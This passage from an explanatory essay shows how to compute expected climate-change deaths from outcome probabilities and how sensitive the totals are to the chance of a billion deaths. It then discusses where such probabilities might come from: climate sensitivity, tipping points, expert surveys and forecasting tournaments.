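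If every existential catastrophe killed eight billion people, a 1 in 1,000 chance of one would add eight million to the expected number of deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance would add 80,000. A disaster that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would not count as existential in Ord's sense, so low estimates of existential risk are weak evidence about the chance of a billion deaths.

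### Calculating expected deaths

Suppose climate change has three possible outcomes. Each adds its toll times its probability to the expected number of deaths.

| Total deaths | Probability | Contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 90% | 18 million |
| 100 million | 9% | 9 million |
| 1 billion | 1% | 10 million |
| Expected deaths | | 37 million |

The most likely death toll is 20 million, but the expected toll is nearly twice that. Although the worst outcome has only a 1% chance, it accounts for 10 million of the expected deaths, more than a quarter of the total.

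Now suppose the chance of a billion deaths is 0.1%, and the remaining 0.9% moves to the lowest outcome. The expected number falls to about 28 million:

20 million × 90.9% + 100 million × 9% + 1 billion × 0.1% = 28.2 million

If the chance is 5% instead, with the added probability again taken from the lowest outcome, the expected number rises to 76 million. Each percentage point of probability moved from 20 million deaths to a billion adds 9.8 million. Two people who agree about everything that research has measured can therefore reach expected numbers that differ almost threefold, if one gives the worst case a 0.1% chance and the other gives it 5%.

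The ordinary cases matter too. If the lowest outcome were 40 million deaths instead of 20 million, the expected number in the first calculation would rise from 37 million to 55 million, a bigger change than removing the billion-death case would make. Better estimates of how many people die of heat in Pakistan could be as useful as better estimates of the worst cases, and they are much easier to get.

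### Where the probabilities could come from

The probabilities for temperature are the best founded. Scientists estimate climate sensitivity from the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, from recent warming and from ancient climates, and can check each kind of evidence against the others. *Parasol Lost* argues that sensitivity may lie towards the top of the IPCC's range. Satellites show the Earth gaining heat faster than most models simulate, and some studies of past climates also point to a high value. The report concedes that the recent acceleration in warming may be partly temporary. Hausfather's results already allow for this kind of uncertainty, and give about a 5% chance that warming will exceed 3.9°C in 2100 on the current-policy path.

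This 5% can help check claims about deaths. Suppose a billion people could die by 2100 only if the world became at least that hot. A 1% overall chance of a billion deaths would then imply a one-in-five chance in such a world, and a 0.1% overall chance would imply one in fifty. Climate science can provide the 5% but not the chance of a billion deaths in that world, which depends on how governments, farmers and armies would behave. Someone who thinks a billion deaths are possible at 3°C would also have to add the chance of that many deaths at the lower temperature.

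Probability estimates for tipping points are much less reliable. Trust and colleagues cite an estimate of a 45% chance that major ocean currents collapse, possibly as early as 2040, but the IPCC expressed medium confidence in 2021 that the Atlantic overturning circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. The thresholds are also uncertain. The central estimate of the Amazon rainforest's threshold is 3.5°C of warming, but it could drop to about 1.5°C if people clear more than 20–25% of the forest. Even a reliable probability of a collapse would not be enough to estimate deaths, because no modern society has lived through one.

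Where data are lacking, researchers can ask experts for estimates. In a survey led by Elmar Kriegler and published in 2009, 43 scientists gave probabilities for five tipping points. From their combined answers, the team calculated at least a 16% chance of triggering one or more of the five with 2–4°C of further warming, and at least a 56% chance with more than 4°C. Such surveys can show how far specialists disagree, but they work best when the question falls within one field, and estimating deaths from a chain of drought, trade bans and war requires knowledge of several.

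Forecasters with good records on short-term questions are another possible source of estimates. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants estimated the chance that some catastrophe, from any cause, would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median was 9% among these forecasters and 20% among experts on the various dangers, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. The forecasters earned their records on questions such as elections and prices, which are settled within a year or two, and nobody has a record of predicting events that happen once in a thousand years. A billion climate deaths spread evenly over a century would also fall outside the tournament's definition, since they would amount to less than 1% of the world's people in any five years.
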